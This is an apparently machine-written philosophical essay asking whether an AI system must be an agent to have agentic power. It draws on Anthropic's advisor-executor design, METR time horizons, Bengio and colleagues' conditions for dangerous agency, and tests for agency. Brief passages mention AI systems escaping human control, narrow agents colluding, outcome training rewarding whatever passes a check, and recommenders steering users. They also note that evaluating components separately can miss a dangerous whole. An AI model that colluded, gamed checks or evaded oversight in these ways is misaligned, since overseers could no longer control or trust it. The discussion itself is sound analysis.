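# Whether an AI system must be an agent to exercise agentic power

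## The question and the words it needs

Engineers now use "AI agent" to mean a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Such a program has agentic power, which is the ability to bring about outcomes over many steps by planning, acting through tools or directing others. The name suggests that only an agent could have this power. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that is so, partly because they disagree about what an agent is, and partly because many AI systems now combine several models that do different jobs, and some of those models only answer questions.

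Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes one such system, which the AI company released in April 2026. The system pairs two language models, an executor and an advisor. The executor is smaller and cheaper, and it runs the whole task: it calls tools, reads the results and tries again. The advisor is larger and more capable, and it never calls tools. When the executor meets a decision it cannot handle well, it calls the advisor and carries on after the advisor returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop.

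According to the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the executor decides only when to call the advisor. It cannot phrase a question, because the server ignores anything it writes in the request and instead gives the advisor the full transcript, including the instructions, the list of tools and every earlier step. The executor receives only the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens (pieces of words). With the newest advisor models, the advice is encrypted, so the developer running the program cannot read the guidance the executor works from.

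Advice can matter a great deal. On BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that take persistent web searching to answer, Anthropic's small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the larger Opus advising it. These are the company's own figures, from one attempt per question, but so large a gap is very unlikely to be luck. A stronger executor gains less. Sonnet, the middle model of the range, improved by 2.7 percentage points on a coding test. The executor performed every action in those runs, and the software listed the advisor as one of the executor's tools, alongside web search. It is not obvious whether the executor, the advisor or only the pair had the power.

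### Models, scaffolds and agents

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. A program picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process to build an answer. The model learns these likelihoods from a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

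A model by itself only produces text. It can write a command to delete a file, but the scaffold has to run the command. The scaffold is the ordinary program code that calls the model, passes on its outputs and connects it to tools. (Some engineers call this a "harness", or divide the work between a harness and a scaffold.) Suppose a user wants a faulty program repaired. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model's output names a tool and how to use it, for example to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs the tests, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This time the output may be an edit to a file. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of turns.

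The programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives the shortest description of the arrangement in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, where he writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had earlier collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter and used a language model to sort them into 13 groups. He considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because in some systems another model sets it.

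*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise counts a system as an AI agent only if it has the loop. Definitions built on the loop tend to hide where an agent's skill comes from. According to the paper, wrapping a language model in a scaffold does not produce a competent agent, and current agents owe much of their skill at planning and tool use to reinforcement learning inside the companies that train the models. Part of what makes the loop work is therefore already in the model, and it stays there when someone removes the tools and uses the model to answer questions.

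Older senses of "agent" are still in use, and *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) lists several. In the most basic sense, anything that does anything is an agent. In Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, an intelligent agent acts effectively and purposefully to achieve goals. Reinforcement learning researchers use the word for a learned policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. An agent can also be someone who acts for somebody else, as an estate agent does, and the goal then belongs to the client.

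Even programmers are unsure how broad the engineering sense should be. A reader commenting on *What makes an AI system an agent?*, a 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, recalled adding a feature to a stock-control program decades ago. The program reordered stock when a shop's supply fell below a level set by its manager. The reader asked whether that was an AI agent, and the linguist Mark Liberman replied that systems "agentic" in that sense are about as old as computers.

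Here an agent is something that selects actions in pursuit of goals, and agency is the capacity to do so, or the exercise of that capacity. Theories of agency differ over what else an agent needs, such as beliefs, or goals that are in some sense its own. They have to address this because of cases like the stock-control program, which selects between ordering and not ordering in a way that keeps the shelves full.

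### What official writing means by "agentic"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definition of an AI system many governments use, tried to clarify the vocabulary in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). Its summary of that paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes two terms that most people use interchangeably. An AI agent is a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated AI agents that divide tasks and pursue complex objectives over longer periods.

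The distinction is clear enough between a single program and a team of programs, but it is less helpful for Anthropic's pair. The advisor acts only by handing text to the executor, so it is doubtful that it counts as an AI agent. If it doesn't, the pair is one agent with an unusually good tool. In defining agentic AI, the OECD also assumes that the co-ordinated parts are agents, and does not address whether a system could do the same work with parts that are not.

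PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account, reports two further distinctions from the full paper. The first is between autonomy, which is acting without direct human involvement, and agency, which involves formulating goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. A thermostat has autonomy but not agency. Combined with the definition of an AI agent, this distinction has the odd result that a program pursuing a goal somebody typed in can be an AI agent without having agency. The second is a four-level scale of autonomy, from systems that only recommend actions and leave the decision to a human, to systems that act with no human involved. An advisor whose recommendations go straight to another program does not fit naturally on that scale, because it only recommends but no human decides whether to act.

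Other public bodies define these terms differently. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no binding legal definition in wide use. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reserves "agentic" for an orchestrator that co-ordinates several sub-agents. Osmond and Jego object that a single model with tools and a goal already qualifies. The G7 governments aim their principles at the most advanced models, which Osmond and Jego think confuses how capable a model is with how a system is built. They write that a huge model that only generates text has "zero agency", while a smaller, older one in a loop with permission to change a database is highly agentic. They are probably right that capability and architecture are different. But Anthropic's advisor is close to their example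 of a system with zero agency, and it doubled the score of the model it advised, so judging that a model has no agency does not establish how much power it has.

In *Lost in Definition*, Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared how leading technology firms and consultancies define an AI agent, looking for seven features that included memory, planning and reliance on a language model. Autonomy was the only feature that all the firms required, and they disagreed on what it is. IBM's and OpenAI's definitions exclude chatbots, while McKinsey's allows a customer-service chatbot to count as a rudimentary agent.

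The three authors write about defence, where the practical problems are easy to see. Testers cannot set a common standard for a category that covers both a simple script and an autonomous decision system. A buyer who contracts for "agentic capabilities" can end up with little more than a chatbot, or with a system that has more autonomy than the buyer realised. When something goes wrong, nobody is sure who had authority over what. The authors propose classifying a system by its place in an organisation's decisions, including whether it generates options, routes information or carries decisions out. That would cover much of what an advisor model does. But they also suggest that advisory tools with low autonomy may need less thorough testing than agents that use tools. For a pair like Anthropic's, such a rule would mean lighter testing for the model that supplies the plans.

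### Three questions in one

"Agentic power" has no standard definition either. The closest thing in the literature is a set of scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI agents by their degree of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, which *Nature* published in August 2026, is organised around the same four dimensions. Those scales grade things that already count as agents. The working definition given at the start leaves open whether a system with agentic power must be an agent, because defining agentic power as the power that agents have would settle the question in advance. Defining it as any large effect on the world would be too broad, since it would include the effects of a volcano. The conditions about many steps and about planning, tools or direction exclude volcanoes without requiring an agent.

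Even with that definition, the question "Must an AI system be an agent to exercise agentic power?" combines three questions that can have different answers.

A component is one part of a system, such as a single model. The first question is whether a component must be an agent to have agentic power. For the advisor, the answer depends on whether planning is enough when another program must carry out every step of the plan. One could say that the advisor has the power and the executor is its instrument, or equally that the advisor only provides information, as a map does, and the power belongs to whatever uses that information.

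The whole system consists of the models together with their scaffold, memory and tools. Whether it is an agent is a separate question from whether its parts are, because agency does not automatically pass from parts to wholes or from wholes to parts. The passengers on a railway platform are all agents, but the crowd they form is not. Some philosophers hold that a company is an agent in its own right, but nobody holds that its payroll software is one. So a person can deny that the advisor, the executor or the scaffold is an agent and still think that the three together are one. A bolder position is that the whole is not an agent either but still has agentic power.

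The verb "exercise" also needs defining. People ordinarily say that an official who orders a town cleared exercises power over it, but they don't say this of a flood that destroys the town. Philosophers of power disagree about whether the difference is intention, control or something else. If exercising power requires intention, a system without intentions might shape events for years without exercising any power. On a less demanding reading, a system exercises power if other things reliably do what its output directs them to do. The advisor would then exercise power over an executor that reliably halts at its stop signal.

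### Four test cases

Every position on these questions has to say something about the following four systems, which differ in only a few respects.

(a) *A model that only answers questions* takes in text, returns text or probabilities, and takes no other action. Anthropic's advisor comes close to this, except that it receives a transcript instead of a question.

(b) *The same model in a loop, with tools and a written goal.* Here the model has affordances, which are the actions open to a system, such as sending messages or running code. The comparison with (a) is realistic, since Anthropic recommends that customers test Opus as an advisor against Opus running the task alone. The trained model is the same in both cases, so if (b) is an agent and (a) is not, the difference must lie in what surrounds the model. The model may still behave differently in each. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture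 the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) finds it a strong and unsubstantiated assumption that one can infer what a model will do inside a scaffold from its answers to questions. The inputs alone differ greatly in scale and complexity.

(c) *A small selector that assigns work to other models* is a coordinator. It determines which model works next, and on what. In *TRINITY* (2025), the coordinator picks one language model from a pool at every turn and gives it one of three roles. A Thinker plans and critiques, a Worker acts directly on the task, and a Verifier checks whether the solution is complete and correct. The coordinator can be less capable than the models it directs. Anthropic's pair also puts a weaker model in charge of the task, but that model receives guidance from the stronger one, whereas TRINITY's coordinator chooses which model does what.

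(d) *The whole arrangement of selector, models and tools.* A system like TRINITY, if given tools, can do everything that (b) can do, perhaps better. In (b), one model plans, acts and judges when the work is finished. In (d), whichever model is serving as Thinker plans, a Worker acts, and the work stops when a Verifier accepts it. The coordinator that assigns these roles may be unable to perform any of them. It is therefore hard to identify which part of (d), if any, is pursuing the goal.

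## How agency differs from multimodality, reasoning and tool use

If an engineer puts a question-answering model in a loop with tools and a written goal, most people in the industry will call it an agent, although the model has learned nothing new. A model can also learn to read images or prove theorems and still only answer questions. Agency and capability can therefore vary separately. They are hard to tell apart in practice because a new product often has better vision, longer reasoning and more tools at once.

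### Vision, reasoning and tools

A multimodal model can take in or produce images, sound or video as well as text. A model that turns an X-ray into a written description is multimodal, but it is not working towards any outcome, since it describes the next X-ray in the same way whatever happens to the patient.

Multimodality lets a system perceive more kinds of input, and poor perception can hold back an otherwise able system. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, rates systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method from software work to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. On visual computer tasks, the length that systems could manage was 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, and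 METR (2026) gives poor perception as one reason.

It is not always clear whether a system that perceives is also acting. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton describe smart glasses that guide the wearer through a task. The system receives the camera feed, gives an instruction, observes the result and adapts the next instruction, while the wearer does all the physical work. Chai and Railton count this system as an agent that acts on its surroundings only through people. Anthropic's advisor is in much the same position, except that a program takes the place of the wearer.

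A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, which helps it get more hard questions right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines reasoning as combining pieces of knowledge to make predictions or take actions, so reasoning can end in a prediction without any action. The paper treats planning as a special kind of reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions will succeed best. A system can therefore plan without acting, as a route planner does when it works out the fastest way to the airport. Reasoning supplies neither a goal nor a means of acting on one, but a system would struggle to pursue a goal over many steps without it.

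Tool use expands what a system can do. Some tools only improve an answer, as when a model uses a calculator for a long multiplication. Others, such as a payment system, change things outside the conversation. A system's reason for using a tool one way rather than another has to come from a goal, not from the tool. But tools do provide feedback. When a system runs a program's tests, it learns whether its last edit worked, and its next step can depend on the result.

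### Seven capacities

Chai and Railton do not look for a single definition of an agent. They describe agency by seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

1. Representation is detecting and representing the surroundings, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness is having or acquiring goals, and directing internal resources such as energy or thought towards them.
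3. Expectation combines these two, and consists in assigning an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. Decision-making is selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or of other criteria.
5. Planning and self-monitoring is forming sequences of actions and carrying them out over time.
6. Learning is noticing when an outcome differs from what the system expected, and revising its expectations.
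7. Autonomy is doing all of this more or less without outside control.

A system's agential profile is the extent to which it has each capacity. Profiles can't be ranked on a single scale, since one system may plan well and learn nothing while another does the reverse. Chai and Railton group the capacities because a system that has them can pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. They use the first six to identify which systems have any agency, and use autonomy to describe how independently a system exercises those six.

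Better vision improves a system's representations, and longer reasoning helps it form expectations and plan. Tools give it more behaviours to choose from and return outcomes it can learn from. None of these additions makes a system goal-directed.

Chai and Railton's examples show that an AI system can be very capable without being an agent. Image classifiers can recognise thousands of kinds of object. AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. Chai and Railton write that people do not usually call either an agent, because neither takes any action other than predicting and categorising.

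Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva and a "smart" robot vacuum cleaner are agents, as long as we remember how limited they are as agents. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a reef to settle. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room by wandering around it, checks the dust level from time to time, and turns itself on or off accordingly. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but its path can't be explained in terms of a task.

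Feedback separates the vacuum cleaner from AlphaFold better than goals or actions do, since one could argue that AlphaFold also has a goal, an accurate prediction, and that producing one is an action. The vacuum cleaner runs until the dust has gone and starts again when the dust returns, so its behaviour depends on the state of the floor. AlphaFold returns a structure, and nothing that happens afterwards changes what it does. A model that answers a question differs from the same model run in a loop in roughly the same way.

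The list gives less guidance at the bottom of the scale. Chai and Railton say that a motion-sensitive light switch, which has one fixed response to a stimulus, does not have much agency, and they set no threshold above it. The stock-control program, which represents the stock and responds to changes in it, would probably also have a low agency profile.

### Three conditions for dangerous agency

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop deep learning, and his co-authors ask a narrower question. They want to know what makes an AI agent dangerous, because they propose to build a powerful system that isn't an agent. They identify three conditions, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence (the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it). They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers that concern them, such as humans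 permanently losing control of it. Removing any one should therefore prevent most of those dangers.

Their example of a mind without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed. They treat the person's affordances as zero, so no amount of intelligence would let the person act on the world. Elsewhere they say that removing a single condition eliminates agency altogether. That is hard to accept in this case, because the person still has goals, makes decisions and would act at once if movement came back. It seems more accurate to say that the person has lost power rather than agency.

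Affordances are also difficult to remove completely. Many people with locked-in syndrome can move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking one eyelid while an assistant read out letters. Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that an AI system confined to an isolated computer still has some affordances because it interacts with its human operators. How much a system can do through such a narrow channel depends on how people or programs use its output.

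To have a goal, on their account, is to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program has one because it prefers winning to losing. They say that a classifier trained in the usual way has none, and a small calculation shows why. The classifier states a probability for each category, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Suppose that half of a set of blurred photographs show cats and half show dogs, and that nothing in the pictures helps to tell them apart. If the classifier states probability *p* for "cat", its average score is

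½ log *p* + ½ log(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* is ½. Training pushes the stated probability towards the true frequency. If the trainer counts every cat double, the first term becomes log *p*, and the best score comes at *p* = ⅔. Bengio and colleagues hold that a classifier weighted like this does have a preference. It is a very thin one, though. The classifier overstates the chance of a cat but does nothing to bring cats about, and a hospital might weight missed tumours in the same way out of ordinary caution.

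Their other example of a system without a goal is a language model that has learned only to continue human text. They add that developers typically make such a model goal-directed by training it further to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. Even without that training, a scaffold can make the whole system goal-directed by putting a goal in the input at every step, so that the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written.

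A system can be an agent without much intelligence. A narrow system for driving a car has a goal and affordances but knows little outside its domain. Bengio and colleagues call such systems agentic and think they might be safe to operate, but worry that several of these systems could collude. A robot vacuum cleaner is a more extreme example, since it is an agent with so little intelligence that nobody fears losing control of it.

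The three conditions therefore describe dangerous agency better than agency in general. A system can be an agent without intelligence, and arguably without affordances. The account also describes a whole system and does not require the three conditions to be in the same component. In Anthropic's pair, the advisor has most of the intelligence, the executor has the tools, and the goal comes from whoever wrote the task. A developer who checks each model separately could find at least one condition weak or missing in each, even though the whole system meets all three.

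### Learning by acting

Chai and Railton argue that acting is a main way of learning, so agency helps to produce intelligence and isn't just something a developer can add to an intelligent system or leave out. When an agent acts on an expectation and the outcome contradicts it, the agent has a reason to correct its picture of the world. They think evolution worked in the same way. Even the earliest organisms had to solve problems of survival and reproduction by acting, and intelligence developed along with the agency that sustained it.

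Chai and Railton's main example from AI is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input, and it came up with entirely new moves. Chai and Railton conclude that the more freely the system acted within the game, the more it could learn.

Bengio and colleagues draw a different lesson from AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. They point out that the rules of Go fit on a page of code. A program with those rules can generate as many games as needed, so playing against itself produces training data from a known model of the world. On this reading, the system needed an accurate model and plenty of computing power, and its agency was incidental. They argue that in science, a system that estimates probabilities can identify the most informative experiment without being trained to pursue goals.

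This reply is strongest for games. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has generally been less successful where a system has to learn how the world works before it can simulate anything. They also say researchers have tried the methods they favour only on theories short enough for fairly small neural networks to write down. Outside games, somebody has to run the experiments, which is the part of learning that Chai and Railton emphasise.

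But the learner and the experimenter can be different. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratory scientists had spent decades working out. Language models learn from text in which people recorded what happened when they tried things. In both cases the knowledge came from actions the system did not take itself. A system can also stop acting after it has learned. Given a position, AlphaZero's network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, and a human player could use it purely for analysis. Chai and Railton are probably right that intelligence depends on agency somewhere in its history, but the system that ends up with it need not be an agent.

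A stronger version of their argument concerns knowledge that goes out of date. A household robot that keeps the fridge stocked has to find out what is in it today, notice when a jar is in the way, and try another grip if the first one slips. No earlier experimenter could have collected those facts. For this kind of work, a system has to learn while it acts, and the capacities on Chai and Railton's list are hard to separate.

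### When training rewards the outcome

Whether reasoning is a neutral capability depends partly on how a model learned to take the extra steps before an answer. Basic training on text compares each piece of the model's output with what a person wrote. Reinforcement learning on outcomes scores only the finished attempt, so there is no correct version of the intermediate steps to compare them with. Training strengthens those steps because they lead to high-scoring results, much as it strengthened AlphaZero's moves because they led to wins.

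There is still a case for calling the resulting model neutral with respect to agency. When the score depends only on whether an answer matches a key, training rewards the model for getting from a question to a correct answer, not for changing anything outside the text. If every reasoning model is an agent because its steps lead to an answer, the word "agent" no longer distinguishes a program that writes proofs from one that runs a business.

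Outcome training differs, however, from the cat-and-dog classifier's training in what it rewards. If a model's evidence makes one answer 60% likely, it does best under the logarithmic score by stating 60%. If it gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, it does best by always giving the likelier answer, and it earns nothing extra by stating its uncertainty. More generally, outcome training rewards whatever passes the check. It isn't limited to mathematics. As METR points out, any task that a program can mark automatically can be used for reinforcement learning, and developers train models extensively in this way.

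Many of those tasks involve tools. If the reward depends on whether a program works after fifty steps of editing and testing, training strengthens a tendency to bring about results outside the model's own text and to recover when a step fails. On Chai and Railton's list, this amounts to some degree of goal-directedness, planning and self-monitoring. Such a model probably keeps some of that tendency when a user takes away the tools and asks it a question, but experiments would be needed to establish how much. Reasoning learned only from graded answers is closer to neutral with respect to agency. Commercial models typically have both sorts of training, and a buyer cannot tell from the label "reasoning" how much of each a model had.

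### What a long time horizon shows

METR's measure of task length is the best-known number for how much AI systems can do by themselves, and people sometimes take it as a measure of agency. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a system should succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert needs. METR runs each system six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) gives for the horizon implies that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

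1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (¼)^(1/β), which would be a quarter of *h* if β were 1.

In January, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729, compared with under four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, so the January numbers are not exactly comparable with later ones. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

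These figures do not measure how long a system can work unattended. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours may take a system far less time. METR always tests a model together with a scaffold, so the figures do not describe the model alone.

The scaffolds can differ a great deal. In February, METR (2026) compared several. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results. Triframe divides the work before every action: an advisor works out a strategy, several actors propose actions, several raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold executes only the highest-rated one. METR had measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and then tried each model in its developer's own coding product. Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, and OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in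 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both a simple loop and a scaffold like Triframe can therefore produce long time horizons, and readers can't tell from the horizon alone which one was used.

A long time horizon is still good evidence of agentic power in software work, because success at METR's long tasks typically requires keeping track of a goal over many dependent steps. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

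METR's time horizons are weaker evidence of agency because of how the tasks are designed. METR supplies the goal, sets clear criteria for success and chooses tasks that need no outside context or interaction with a person. The results therefore cannot show whether a system would form a goal, question one or keep to it when the instructions ran out. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models answering without a chain of thought, so a time horizon does not presuppose explicit reasoning either. Two philosophers could accept every number METR has published and still disagree about which of the systems are agents, if one thinks that agents need beliefs and the other thinks that they need only a suitable pattern of behaviour.

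## Accounts on which agency is a fact about the system

Philosophers who think that agents need beliefs usually treat agency as something a system has or lacks regardless of who is observing it. Several theories share this assumption but disagree about whether agency depends on the states that cause a system's behaviour, the program built around a model, what the system would do if the world worked differently, or how the system keeps itself in existence.

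### Beliefs and desires

The traditional view is that an agent acts on beliefs and desires. The philosopher Christian List (2025) applies this view to AI in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defining an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A belief represents what things are like, while a desire represents a state of things to be achieved or ranks several such states. These definitions don't mention a brain or consciousness. List treats intentional agency as one of three conditions for free will, along with having alternatives to choose from and having control over one's actions, but it also works as an account of agency by itself.

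List tests whether a system has such states by asking whether they help to explain what it does. He takes this test from Daniel Dennett, but he treats a good explanation as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett sometimes treats it as the definition. List compares such an explanation to a driving licence, which is a sign that somebody can drive but isn't the ability itself.

The main objection is that a language model only minimises a loss function, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the text. It may also answer a question differently when a user rewords it, which something with stable beliefs would not do. List replies with an argument from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann. Someone who only wants to win a board game, or to get from Prague to Toronto, will do better with accurate beliefs about the world. Similarly, a model that only has to predict text may acquire internal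 states that work as beliefs, because they improve its predictions. Whether it has them is largely an empirical question. List cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which found individual "neurons" in language models that track places and dates. The study also found that these representations persisted when the wording changed.

This reply works better for beliefs than for desires. An internal map of New York helps a model predict sentences about New York, but it doesn't show that the model wants anything. A model might have many beliefs and no desires, in which case it would not be an intentional agent. The evidence for a desire has to come from something else, such as the system repeatedly trying new routes to the same result when the first one fails. Such evidence is much easier to get from a model running in a loop than from one that answers a single question.

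List also answers the objection that AI systems are just mechanisms by pointing out that people are mechanisms too. A complete account of someone's neurons would not make it false that she voted for a party because she preferred its policies. He doesn't count every mechanism as an agent, though. A chess computer seems to choose the move it rates best, but we can also describe it as a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. He thinks this plainer explanation works just as well, so we don't need to view the computer, or a simpler device such as a thermostat, as a choice-making agent. He notes in a footnote that if we can state the chess computer's rule only by mentioning the quantity it maximises, we may not have removed the goal from the explanation.

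According to the paper, a system that acts only when prompted can still be an agent, much as a hibernating animal is an agent whose agency is dormant. The paper also attributes free will to the AI system as a whole, not to the computer that runs it. If the same holds for intentional agency, the system with the beliefs and desires could include a scaffold and a memory as well as a model.

### Beliefs and desires in a text file

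Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini look for beliefs and desires in a place that anyone can inspect. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss "language agents", which are language models inside a program that lets them observe, remember and plan. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program runs each character as follows:

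1. It starts with a backstory in plain English that gives the character's job, relationships and goals.
2. It records what the character observes as sentences in a "memory stream".
3. It asks the model how important each memory is and which ones are relevant now.
4. It asks the model to draw general conclusions from them, for example about the character's relationships.
5. It asks the model for a plan for the day, adds the plan to the memory stream and has the character act on it, with revisions when something unexpected happens.

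On this account, the best candidate for a character's belief is a sentence in the memory stream, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence there that describes something the character wants. They are candidates because of how the program uses them. One character's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. It would be hard to explain what those conversations had in common without referring to the goal.

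A bare model has no such files, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that by itself it cannot form memories or execute long-term plans. They compare it to a cerebral cortex, which does most of an agent's thinking but is not the agent, and they take the agent to be the wrapped system.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then check this result against the main theories of belief and desire. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner easily meets this condition. But they accept that, on theories like Stalnaker's, a simple reinforcement learning system could also have beliefs, even with no written sentences. A program like Smallville's is therefore not the only way to make an agent, so the lack of files doesn't by itself prove that a bare model isn't one.

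On some stricter theories, desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, so a system without conscious experience has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that few theories of belief connect belief to consciousness, and that we could know visiting aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious.

A more basic objection is that the files only give the appearance of agency. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, call the agency of systems built on language models an "agentic facade". The computer does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and they argue that describing this with words like "belief" and "planning" adds no mathematical detail. They also report the criticism that such systems have no goals apart from their prompts.

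List's point about neurons answers the part about arithmetic. As for the prompts, an employee whose manager tells her to organise a party has the goal of organising one, even though it wasn't her idea. A researcher could also run an experiment on Smallville that is impossible with people, by deleting the sentence about the party, running the town again and seeing whether the invitations stop. List calls a state a difference-making cause of an action if, in similar circumstances, the action would happen with the state and would not happen without it. A sentence that passed this test would function at least partly as a desire.

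### Systems that would act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The definition is meant to let experiments settle whether a system is an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, however effectively it blocks the pipe, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

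Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7, while going left gives 0.3, so the mouse should go right. Suppose instead that an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, so that *q* = 0.1, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. Going right then gives 0.3 and going left gives 0.7, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch. It will also switch if the cheese usually stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

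Further experiments show that the mouse's position matters to it only as a means to the cheese. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice. If its choice stops affecting where it goes, it has no reason to respond to the location of the cheese either. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that finds the decisions and goals in a system. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally.

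On Kenton and colleagues' account, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if the heater started to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent after training ends, because only retraining would change it, while the training process is an agent. This seems to put the agency in the wrong place, since the trained system is what acts. Kenton and colleagues reply that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

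The definition can also help identify influence that an engineer has tried to remove. Recommendation systems may push users towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people started to react differently to what they saw, the predictions would change and so would the recommendations. The system would be adapting to the way it influences people, so on this account it influences them in a goal-directed way.

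Many reinforcement learning systems pair an actor, which picks actions, with a critic, which estimates the reward each action would bring. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in such a pair. The critic tries to make its estimates accurate, and the actor tries to pick the action with the highest estimate. In a coarser model that leaves out the estimates, they find a single agent pursuing reward. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to affect the world. Anthropic's advisor and executor are a similar pair, and assessing the advisor alone could lead to the same mistake.

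The main objection, which Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, is that whether this method finds an agent depends entirely on which variables are chosen for the model, and that the choice is arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues agree that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the variables, but they give rules for choosing them. For example, it must be clear how to measure and change each variable. These rules exclude careless choices but still allow more than one set of variables. Two people who agree on the variables can nonetheless settle by experiment whether there is an agent. On this account, agency is a fact about a system under a chosen description, which is a weaker claim than List's.

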